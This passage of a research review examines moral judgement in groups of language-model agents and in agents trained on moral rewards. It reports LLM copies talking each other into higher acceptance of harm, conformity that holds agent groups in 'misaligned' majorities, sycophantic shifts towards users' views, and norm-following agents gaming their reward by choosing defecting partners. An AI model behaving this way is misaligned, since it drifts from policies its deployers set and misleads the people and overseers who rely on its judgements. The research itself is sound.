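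The experiment used GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable someone's decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus and to change their ratings if the arguments justified it. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

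The main dilemmas were either personal, involving direct harm such as pushing one person to their death to save five, or impersonal, involving indirect harm such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. Keshmirian and colleagues treated a higher rating as more utilitarian because the decision being rated breaks a moral rule to produce a better overall outcome.

### The size of the shift

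Across all models and both kinds of dilemma, the coefficient for being in a group was 0.31, which means that the odds of a rating above any given level were e^0.31, or about 1.36, times as high for copies in a group as for solo copies. If solo copies rated a decision above 3 in 30% of cases, copies in a group would do so in about 37%.

For personal dilemmas alone, the coefficient was 0.594, which would raise the 30% to about 44%. The change for impersonal dilemmas was not significant. A later conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues gives slightly different coefficients, 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones, but the same pattern.

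All six models shifted in the same direction, but by such different amounts that the pooled figures are a poor guide to any one model. Gemma had the largest coefficient, 1.65, which would raise the 30% to 69%. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, 0.57, and its shift was clear only in groups of three or more.

The models also differed when they worked alone. On personal dilemmas, GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 2.66 and QwQ gave 3.56. The coefficient for that gap was 2.13, larger than the shift any model showed in a group. For a hospital setting up a panel, the choice of model could matter more than whether the copies talk to one another.

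Other kinds of dilemma gave less consistent results. On a set based on historical events, the group coefficient was 2.12, which multiplies the odds by about eight. But on a set that compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, Qwen3's ratings for acts rose (1.59), Qwen2.5's fell (−1.23), and GPT-4.1's ratings for omissions fell (−1.92).

### How two copies talk each other up

In one sample discussion, a wartime doctor plans to carry out fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children. The parent must choose which child, and if the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. Two copies rated the acceptability of choosing:

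| Round | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private rating | 7 | 6 |

The first messages added relevant considerations, such as that the parent acts under coercion. In the second round, one copy called the choice an act of "moral resilience". After that, the copies mostly repeated each other, yet their ratings kept rising, and more than once a copy raised the possibility that an even higher score was warranted. Neither copy developed the case against choosing. Some of the early rise may be persuasion, but the later rise looks more like conformity, since each copy accepted the other's rating and then looked for reasons to raise it.

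Groups of people also become more utilitarian, but apparently not in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces the highlights of a study by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, in which groups made more utilitarian judgements than individuals did. The discussion did not change people's individual judgements, so they had accepted a group verdict they did not necessarily believe, which is close to acquiescence. In the sample discussion between copies, by contrast, the private ratings were at least as high as the public ones. That doesn't establish convergence, because both copies still had the whole conversation in their context when they gave their private ratings.

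People in groups were also less stressed after responding to the dilemmas, which may have made it easier for them to approve of harm. The models' arguments showed a loosely similar pattern. A classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments. But this difference in wording is only weak evidence of what caused the higher ratings.

### The search for a cause

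Keshmirian and colleagues used two psychological tests to look for an explanation. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separates two attitudes that utilitarians combine. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, including strangers, and instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people for the sake of a greater good. The first version of the paper states that, across all models, impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups. Its own estimates for each model suggest otherwise (an asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance):

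| Model | Change in impartial beneficence | Change in instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27* | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23* | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12* | −0.43* |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Five of the six estimates for impartial beneficence are negative, and the only positive one is close to zero. The signs may be wrong, since the paper elsewhere describes some negative coefficients as increases. But reversing every sign in the table would create another problem, because the results would then show that groups became less willing to accept instrumental harm.

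The later versions don't resolve the conflict. The poster does not repeat the claim of a pooled rise, but it describes GPT-4.1 as more "beneficence-oriented" in groups, which contradicts the −1.15 in the table. In the published paper's abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues write that the models showed "diverse profiles", with enhanced impartiality as one example. The rise in ratings on personal dilemmas is therefore much better established than any explanation based on impartiality.

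The other test, the CNI model, distinguishes sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. It varies whether acting or not acting leads to the better outcome, and whether the better option respects or breaks a norm. An agent that cares only about consequences favours the better outcome in every version, while one that cares only about norms changes its answer when the norm changes. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, a study of human groups by Marta Rokosz and colleagues found that only sensitivity to consequences increased.

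When Keshmirian and colleagues combined the six language models, ratings rose significantly only where acting both produced the better outcome and respected the norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But respect for norms or a preference for action would also raise these ratings. The result also can't explain why groups became more willing to break a norm in personal dilemmas.

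The models' profiles differed, and some changed between versions of the work. The first version describes GPT-4.1 as mostly following rules but making exceptions when the benefit is large, while the poster describes it as an impartial utilitarian. Llama 3.3 became more favourable to actions with better outcomes, but also to some with worse ones. Qwen2.5 changed little outside personal dilemmas.

### Discussion partners

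Pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself could reverse the shift. On the poster, the group coefficient was 0.29 for pairs of copies and −0.30 for pairs of different models. Pairs of models of different sizes had a coefficient of 1.40, so mixing models does not always reduce the effect.

Keshmirian and colleagues also had a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning, to test whether longer reflection alone raises ratings. According to Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a summary of the paper, it did not, which would suggest that the exchange between agents matters. But the summary also describes the 1.40 for pairs of different sizes as a move away from utilitarianism. This seems to contradict the poster, so the summary's account of the self-criticism test needs confirmation.

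Assigned moral views also made a difference. When both agents were told to reason as deontologists, their ratings moved towards utilitarianism by 0.377 between the first round and the joint judgement. When one agent was a deontologist and the other a utilitarian, the ratings moved away from it by 0.323. Keshmirian and colleagues see such mixed pairs as a promising way to undo the shift towards utilitarianism. But the fall in the mixed pair's ratings suggests that the utilitarian changed its ratings more than the deontologist did, so adding a deontologist to restore balance may replace one bias with another.

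### Whether the shift is an error

Like the Reddit disputes, these dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. A utilitarian could welcome the shift, because under utilitarianism pushing someone and flipping a switch are equally acceptable if they have the same consequences. If a model working alone rates pushing as less acceptable, a rise in acceptability ratings limited to personal dilemmas makes its judgements more consistent. A deontologist would reply that the lower solo rating was right, because pushing someone uses that person as a means.

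A higher rating isn't always more utilitarian. In the case of the two children, refusing to choose leads to both deaths, so people with many different moral views might forgive a parent who saves one. The copies justified their rising scores largely by saying that people under extreme duress deserve empathy instead of strict judgement. Discussion may therefore make models more lenient towards the decision-maker. Researchers could test this by asking about people who refuse to cause harm in the same dilemmas. If discussion also raises the ratings of refusals, leniency would explain the results better than utilitarianism.

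The first version's results on the Oxford scale raise a similar doubt. A consistent utilitarian accepts harming some people because everyone's welfare counts equally. If groups accept more harm without showing more concern for strangers, they have adopted only the more dangerous part of utilitarianism. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues had found the reverse pattern in most of the 15 models they tested individually, which favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm.

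When agents represent other people, the shift can be a fault even if utilitarianism is true, because those people may not have authorised it. Keshmirian and colleagues give the example of clinical agents that come to accept sacrificing a patient, despite a doctor's duty not to harm. The hospital could decide to change its policy on harm, but that policy shouldn't change by accident because the hospital ran three copies of a model instead of one.

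### Majorities in large groups

Copies can also influence one another without exchanging arguments. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies choosing between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Each agent started with an assigned opinion. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. Agents gave no reasons and did not see their own earlier answers. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

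The final result could depend heavily on how many agents began with each opinion. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that began evenly divided always moved towards self-identification. When 35 to 40 of the 50 agents began in favour of biological sex classification, some runs ended with that opinion and others with self-identification. When 45 did, almost every run ended with biological sex classification.

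This did not happen on every topic or with every model. Gemma's groups always moved towards renewable energy, however many agents began by favouring fossil fuels. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B always moved towards self-identification on the question that had divided Gemma's runs.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues modelled each choice as a competition between the agent's own bias and the pull of the majority. Let *m* be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly divided. The probability that the next agent chooses A is then:

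P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(*m* + *h*)))

Here *h* is the model's bias, which is positive if the model favours A, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. (De Marzo and colleagues write the formula with a hyperbolic tangent, which gives the same values.) The curve fitted nearly all the combinations of model and topic. It is also the standard description of a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

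### How a starting majority can hold a group

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, so that an agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. For a group of 50, the formula gives:

| Agents now supporting A | Their share of the group | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 30% | 23% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% |

If the chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share, support for A tends to grow. With 25 supporters, it grows until about 49 of the 50 agents support A. With 20 supporters, the chance equals the share, so the group is at a tipping point. With 15 or five supporters, support tends to shrink until only one or two remain. Every agent still has the same slight bias towards A, but the majority for B outweighs it when an agent chooses.

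A lucky run of choices could eventually free the group, but this may take a very long time. A stronger bias would remove the trap. If *h* were 0.3, an agent facing five supporters of A and 45 of B would choose A 12% of the time, slightly more than A's 10% share, so the group would slowly move back towards A. When β is 2, a majority for the disfavoured opinion can last only if *h* is below about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, no such majority can last.

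Conformity can also exaggerate a weak preference. In this example, a group that starts evenly split, made of copies of a model that leans 60–40 towards A, ends up supporting A by about 49 to 1. An observer who sees only the final vote would greatly overestimate how strongly the model favours A.

The measured values put more than 60% of the topics inside the danger zone for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with about 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. On 20 topics for each model, the calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that recovered. They also found that a minority of agents that never change their position can sometimes shift a group permanently.

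### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The definition depends on the model's own preference, not on whether that preference is right. For example, one of the pairs is pizza and pasta, and neither choice is wrong. If a model had a harmful bias, a group that conformity held in the opposite position would behave better but still count as misaligned.

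The test also uses a very bare form of social influence. Agents saw short labels with no description of the issue, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. An agent that can explain its view, or knows what it said before, might resist a majority more. That reluctance to change could also make the problem worse, because agents that had already joined the wrong majority would be slower to leave.

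Within these limits, the pattern appeared with all five versions of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500 agents, although the prompt's wording could move a particular topic into or out of the danger zone. In larger groups, the models' own bias tended to weaken, while the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly.

Earlier work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that more advanced models follow majorities more closely. De Marzo and colleagues cite this finding and warn that the problem may therefore grow as models improve. Their own comparisons within three model families offer limited support for this warning. The larger model usually followed the majority more, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

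### What a test of one agent can miss

A developer who tests a single copy of a model on a moral question can't tell from its answer how far its rating will rise over six rounds of discussion with other copies, or how strongly a majority would influence it.

Two models can get the same result in such a test but respond differently to a majority. The model in the example and another with β at 0.5 and *h* at 0.4 both choose A 60% of the time when nothing pulls them either way. When 45 of 50 agents support B, the first model chooses A 6% of the time and the second 40%. The first will stay with the majority for B, while the second will soon leave it.

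Developers can measure this kind of conformity in a single agent by showing it lists with different majorities. The shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found develops through the agents' own messages, so a test for it would have to let the copies communicate.

As in the Reddit debates, it also matters whether agents first answer separately or in turn. If 50 agents with the 60–40 lean first answer independently, the chance that 30 or more pick B is less than 1%, so the group will rarely start on the wrong side of the tipping point. If they answer in turn, the first agent picks B 40% of the time. The second agent sees unanimous support for B and, if the formula holds for such a small group, chooses A only about 3% of the time. Asking for private first answers would protect a group from an accidental majority, but not from a bias that all its members share.

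### Different personas on the same model

Giving copies different personas may not make them independent. A persona can change which option an agent favours at first without much changing its tendency to follow a majority, since the same parameters still produce every answer. De Marzo and colleagues did not test personas, but Keshmirian and colleagues' poster gives some reason for concern. Its two deontologists started with the view they were instructed to hold but still moved towards utilitarianism. Agents that did not express their assigned values even at the start would be less independent still.

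Shared weaknesses reduce the value of a vote. If five advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they are always wrong together, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single adviser. A panel of copies probably falls somewhere between the two, and differences in its members' names and arguments don't show how often their errors coincide.

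Using different models should help, as it did in Sela's policy debates, but it may not be enough. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases across the 100 topics, most strongly within the same family. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals. A hospital that wants independent judgements would have to check whether its models make the same mistakes, even if they come from different companies.

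## Agents trained with different moral rewards

Copies of a model given different personas may keep the same underlying habits. A developer could instead train each agent on its own moral view. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) tried this with small learning programs in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote each moral view as a reward formula, so they didn't need human raters or a judge model to score the agents, and let the agents learn by playing one another.

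The agents play a simple game many times without communicating in words, and each adjusts its moves to what the other does. This is not negotiation, because neither agent makes offers or gives reasons. The reward formulas also stay fixed, so an agent can change its conduct but not its moral view.

### The game and the rewards

The main game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs in the 2023 study, with the agent's own payoff first:

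| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns the agent one more point in that round than cooperating would, whatever its partner does. But if both defect, they get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

Let *R* be the agent's payoff in a round and *R*′ its partner's. The agents receive these rewards:

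- **Selfish:** *R*.
- **Utilitarian:** *R* + *R*′.
- **Norm-following:** −5 if the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Tennant and colleagues call this agent deontological.
- **Equality:** 1 − |*R* − *R*′| / (*R* + *R*′), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
- **Kindness:** 5 if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mixed:** the average of the equality reward and the kindness reward, with the latter scaled down to a maximum of 1.

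The last three stand for virtue ethics. Suppose the partner cooperated in the previous round and does so again. If the agent defects, the payoffs are 4 and 1. The utilitarian reward is 5, the norm-following reward is −5 and the equality reward is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The table compares this with cooperating, and with the same choice against a partner that defects in both rounds:

| Partner, in both rounds | Agent's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Norm-following | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
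|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defect | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defects | Cooperate | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defects | Defect | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a cooperative partner, every agent except the selfish one gets more reward from cooperating than from defecting. With a defector, the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents still get more from cooperating, the equality agent gets more from defecting, and the norm-following agent gets 0 for either action.

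### Pairs of learners

Each agent saw both players' previous moves and kept a running estimate of the long-term reward from each possible move. It moved at random at first and gradually relied more on its estimates. Every pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. In every run, the utilitarian, norm-following, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited them.

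By its own standard, the utilitarian agent is right to accept this in any single round, since the total is 5 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects. But the total would be 6 if it could get the selfish agent to cooperate too, and a partner that always cooperates gives a selfish agent no reason to do so. The norm-following agent's norm allows it to defect against a defector, but its reward gives it no reason to. Its cooperation with defectors must come from something other than the moral view, perhaps the way the program chooses between moves with equal estimates.

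The equality agent protected itself better, since it and the selfish agent defected against each other in every run. But two equality agents also defected against each other half the time, because mutual defection, at 2 points each, is as equal as mutual cooperation, at 3 points each. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues traced this to slow learning, since the equality agent gradually learned to cooperate fully when given many more rounds.

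The same reward formulas led to different results in two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator.

| Game | Selfish agent and a cooperative moral agent both cooperate | Selfish agent exploits its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 100% |
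| Volunteer's dilemma | Over 40% | 56–57% |
| Stag hunt | Over 55% | At most 43% |

How badly a moral agent fares therefore depends on both its training and the payoffs. Designers of the agents' environment can reduce exploitation by changing the payoffs, without retraining the agents.

Combining two virtues did not protect the mixed agent, which behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. Its reward for cooperating with a defector (0.7) is still higher than its reward for defecting (0.5). *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a philosophical critique of such methods, favours keeping several reward functions separate so that each can represent a different moral reason. But it notes that under a fixed ranking, one reason always outweighs another by the same standard, whatever the situation. Fixed weights like the mixed agent's have a similar drawback. Jiminy's written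 precedence rules, by contrast, could change when the device found a threat.

### Agents that choose their partners

People can often avoid those who have cheated others, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good reputation. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose partners in populations of 16. They used the selfish, utilitarian, norm-following, equality and kindness agents, plus an anti-social opposite of each of the four moral types. For example, the opposite of the utilitarian tries to minimize the total payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

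In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round. Cooperating with a defector now earned 0 points instead of 1, and mutual defection earned each player 1 instead of 2.

By the end, about 70% of the population cooperated when most agents were utilitarian or kind, but only about 60% did when most were norm-following. The norm-following agents themselves cooperated nearly all the time, but they mostly chose anti-social partners, who then defected against them.

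This happens because the norm penalises an agent only for defecting against a cooperator. The agents moved at random 5% of the time, so even one that had learned to cooperate would defect by accident in about 2.5% of rounds. With a cooperative partner, each accident incurs a penalty of 5, for an expected loss of 0.125 per round. There is no penalty if the partner always defects, so a defector is the safest partner for an agent trained only to avoid breaking the norm.

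Such a norm is meant to protect cooperators from betrayal, but here it benefited the agents that betray them. The norm-following agents earned the fewest game points of any type, but their moral reward often stayed high, so a developer who monitored only that reward would have seen little wrong. An AI delegate with a similar reward might avoid breaking promises by dealing only with parties it had made no promises to.

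Unexpectedly, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were in the majority, while in most other populations it almost always defected. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents themselves cooperating 40% of the time. But a partner that cooperated 40% of the time whatever the selfish agent did would give it no reason to cooperate. A more likely explanation is that equality agents get their full reward by making the same move as their partner. If they learn to copy their partner's last move, cooperating with them brings the selfish agent more reward later.

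A later theoretical paper, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), proves for two partner-selection rules that cooperation can emerge only if agents vary in how they behave. If all agents defect equally often, there is no better partner to choose. In the long run, agents tend to end up either always cooperating or always defecting.

### Moral rewards for a language model

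The agents in these early experiments were trained only on the game. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the same idea to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. The model received a prompt containing the 2024 payoffs and both players' last moves, and had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt did not mention cooperation, defection or the prisoner's dilemma. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a number of parameters equal to about 5% of the model's total. The penalty was 3 for breaking the norm and 6 for any answer other than the two actions.

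In the main experiment, the model's opponent played tit-for-tat, which means that it copied the model's previous move. After 1,000 training episodes, the results depended on the reward:

- With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect.
- With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate.
- With the norm-following reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator. It also cooperated more generally, which the reward didn't ask for.
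- With game points plus the norm penalty, it cooperated about half the time, but still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

The selfish model did badly even on its own reward. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from that round, which would favour defection. This would also explain why the utilitarian model cooperated so readily, since cooperating raises the two players' combined points for the round from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects.

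When two models learned against each other, the results were similar, though models trained with the utilitarian reward or the combined reward defected slightly more. Moral training could partly undo selfish training. A model trained for 500 episodes on the selfish reward and then 500 on a moral one became more cooperative, and in later tests behaved much like a model trained only on the moral reward.

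The prompt always asked the model to choose the action that would earn it "the highest possible score in points", so training on a moral reward taught the model to act against the literal instruction. This would be useful if someone tried to talk a delegate out of its values. But the experiment doesn't show that training works better than a persona, because when Tennant and colleagues described the moral values in an untrained model's prompt, the model gave valid answers too rarely for them to measure any effect.

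*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses worked examples instead of rewards. It defines a selfish agent and a moral agent with separate formulas, and calculates each agent's best moves in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the players take turns. It then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those moves. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but any mistake in a formula carries over into the examples.

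### How far the conduct carried over

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four games they had not seen, against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" to check that the models had not just memorised the old labels. The norm-following model still almost never defected against a cooperator, and mostly defected against defectors. In training it had tended to cooperate in general, so it behaved less consistently in situations its reward did not cover.

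The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, even when this lowered the players' combined score. In one game, both players get 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. Against an opponent that moves at random, defecting gives an average combined score of 4, and cooperating gives 1. The model still cooperated, so it had learned the move that raises the combined score in the prisoner's dilemma rather than the general aim of raising that score.

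The same game also shows a weakness in how the study scored the norm. If two agents followed the norm perfectly and both started by cooperating, each would be penalized for switching, so they would keep cooperating and get 1 point each instead of 4. Both would get a perfect moral score, even though neither would be protecting the other from anything.

Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, so that "action2" meant cooperating, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse. Reversing the order of the rows and columns in the payoff table had a similar effect. The models had partly learned to pick a certain word or position. When the prompt described the payoffs in sentences, the models' choices changed little. When it gave no payoffs and asked about cleaning a shared home, their choices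 became closer to random, though the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general moral view. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, and instead trains models on the reasoning that leads to a decision. The swapped labels support both objections. A model that had to explain which action helped whom might have detected the change in labels, although it could also learn to justify choices it makes out of habit.

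### Cooperating without being exploited

A moral agent could avoid exploitation if it learned to treat different partners differently, and training it with varied partners seems an obvious way to teach this. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) created such partners by varying how much weight each agent gave to others' rewards. Each agent learned from *r* cos θ + *r*′ sin θ, where *r* is its own reward and *r*′ is the average reward of the others. At θ = 0° the agent is selfish, and at 45° both terms have equal weight.

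A selfish agent then trained against these partners. In games like the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma, it learned to adapt to its partner, which in some situations helped it deal with new partners. In the game based on the prisoner's dilemma, it learned one fixed way of playing and did poorly with new partners. Training against varied partners therefore isn't enough to teach an agent to adapt if the same move earns the most reward against all of them.

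*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) had more success with Qwen2.5-7B and the training method Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated almost fully with one another and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a more complex game about dividing items, they also cooperated with agents trained to raise the players' total reward, who were in effect utilitarians, and avoided exploitation by agents trained only on their own reward. This addresses the problem Tennant and colleagues found in 2023. But a strategy that protects the agent using it is not the same as a moral view, and an agent may have good moral reasons to help someone who will not return the favour.

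### Models without moral training in the games

Many language models cooperate to some extent without any training on these games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models current at the time. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that grows and is then split evenly. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions, about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting users' privacy and making a cleaning product without harming the environment. In the main experiments, the opponent always cooperated or always defected. The models had no explicit goal and couldn't talk to their opponents.

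| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Matched opponent's previous move, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Every model cooperated more when the story made the moral stakes clear, but none did so consistently. Their behavior also depended strongly on the game and on some of the moral framings, and for some models on what the opponent did. A developer who tested an agent in only one of these settings could badly misjudge how it would act in another.

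Backmann and colleagues count cooperation as the moral choice even against an opponent that always defects. An agent that always copied its opponent's last move would therefore score only about 50% for cooperation but 100% for matching. Claude came closest to this pattern, so its middling cooperation score probably reflects reciprocity more than a weak concern for morality.

Whether it is acceptable to defect in return depends on who is harmed. If a business partner misreports its earnings, misreporting one's own in return harms only that partner. But in the privacy story, where two companies compete for users, a company that violates its users' privacy harms them whether or not its rival does the same. The reward that punishes defecting only against a cooperator would not punish a company for violating privacy once its rival had done so.

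The utilitarian reward would not count the harm to users either. Suppose two companies are competing for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50 users, and if only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. The total is 100 either way, so a reward that adds up the two companies' payoffs is the same for both outcomes. The users have no payoff in the game, so an agent trained on this reward would have no reason to consider them.

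### When the order of considerations matters

Unlike a payoff table, which fixes the relevant facts, a conversation lets each side choose what to mention and when. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects moral advice in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations using 200 dilemmas that had no obviously right answer. In each conversation, a user described a dilemma and gave one reason for an action and one against it. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

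Reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. The later reason usually had more influence. This effect was significant only when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one also changed the recommendation in 10–24% of cases. The models ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather, so they were not simply reacting to anything new.

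Some of this may be sycophancy, because a user who raises an objection after the model's first answer may seem to want a different one. When users stated their own view outright, GPT and both Gemini models shifted towards it by 2–6.5% of the scale on average. Claude did not shift significantly, but its recommendations still depended on the order of the reasons, so sycophancy towards stated opinions can't explain the whole effect.

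Tennant and colleagues studied advice to people, not bargaining between agents. If the effect also occurs in bargaining, the agent that speaks last would have an advantage unrelated to its moral view or the quality of its arguments. A protocol could reduce this advantage by collecting both sides' reasons and presenting them in a single message before either agent responds.

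## Training a model to negotiate between values

The agents trained on moral rewards learned which move to make in a game, but did not have to reach an agreement through conversation. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to the conversation itself. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter language model, argued about dilemmas from opposed positions and were rewarded when they reached a good agreement. After training, the copies agreed more often and sooner, and another language model usually rated their solutions above the original model's. However, they received no reward for refusing a bad deal.

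### How the negotiations ran

The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 1,100 dilemmas. About 40% concern friends, partners or relatives, 30% high-stakes professional decisions and 30% small matters of etiquette, such as a coworker taking credit for shared ideas. One professional dilemma is a version of the ventilator case, in which the last ventilator could go to a young parent or to an elderly scientist whose research might save thousands.

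Gemini also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, and the software drew one pair for each dilemma. Some pairs differ over moral priorities. One persona, for example, puts personal gain and convenience above everything else. Many other pairs differ only in working style. In one, the first persona wants the answer as a formal business memo and the second wants a friendly conversation. A model can learn to reconcile those preferences without learning anything about equal treatment and life-years.

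Each negotiation followed the same steps:

1. The first agent, whose parameters the training will change, makes a proposal.
2. The second agent replies. It is a frozen copy of the model as it stands at that point in training.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads the exchange and decides whether the two have settled on one concrete plan.
4. If they haven't, they take another turn, up to a maximum of seven.
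5. If they agree, the first agent writes up the solution and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they run out of turns, the score is 0.

Both agents had instructions to stay true to their personas, take each other's aims into account as far as they could infer them, and increase "Collective Agency", the value the score also measures.

The judge scores the write-up, but training adjusts the words of the dialogue that led to it, because Anantaprayoon and colleagues wanted to improve the negotiating and regard the write-up as a fairly simple summary. One score covers the whole conversation, so a clever proposal, a needless concession and a polite phrase all get the same credit.

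### Eight attempts at one dilemma

A score of 4 doesn't show whether a conversation deserves encouragement, because an easy dilemma might produce a 5 nearly every time. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing several attempts at the same task. Here the model negotiated each dilemma eight times with the same pair of personas, and random choices of words sent the conversations in different directions. The training program then converted each score *r* into an advantage:

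advantage = (*r* − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes the words of that conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage has a stronger effect, up to a cap on how far one update can go.

Suppose seven conversations end in agreements that score 4, and the eighth fails and scores 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32. Each success gets 0.5/1.32, or +0.38, and the failure gets −3.5/1.32, or −2.65. Training therefore pushes against the failed conversation seven times as hard as it pushes towards any one of the others. Other groups of scores work out as follows:

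| Scores in the group | Advantage of each agreement | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 4s and one 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven 1s and one 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Six 4s and two 0s | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Eight 4s | 0 | – |
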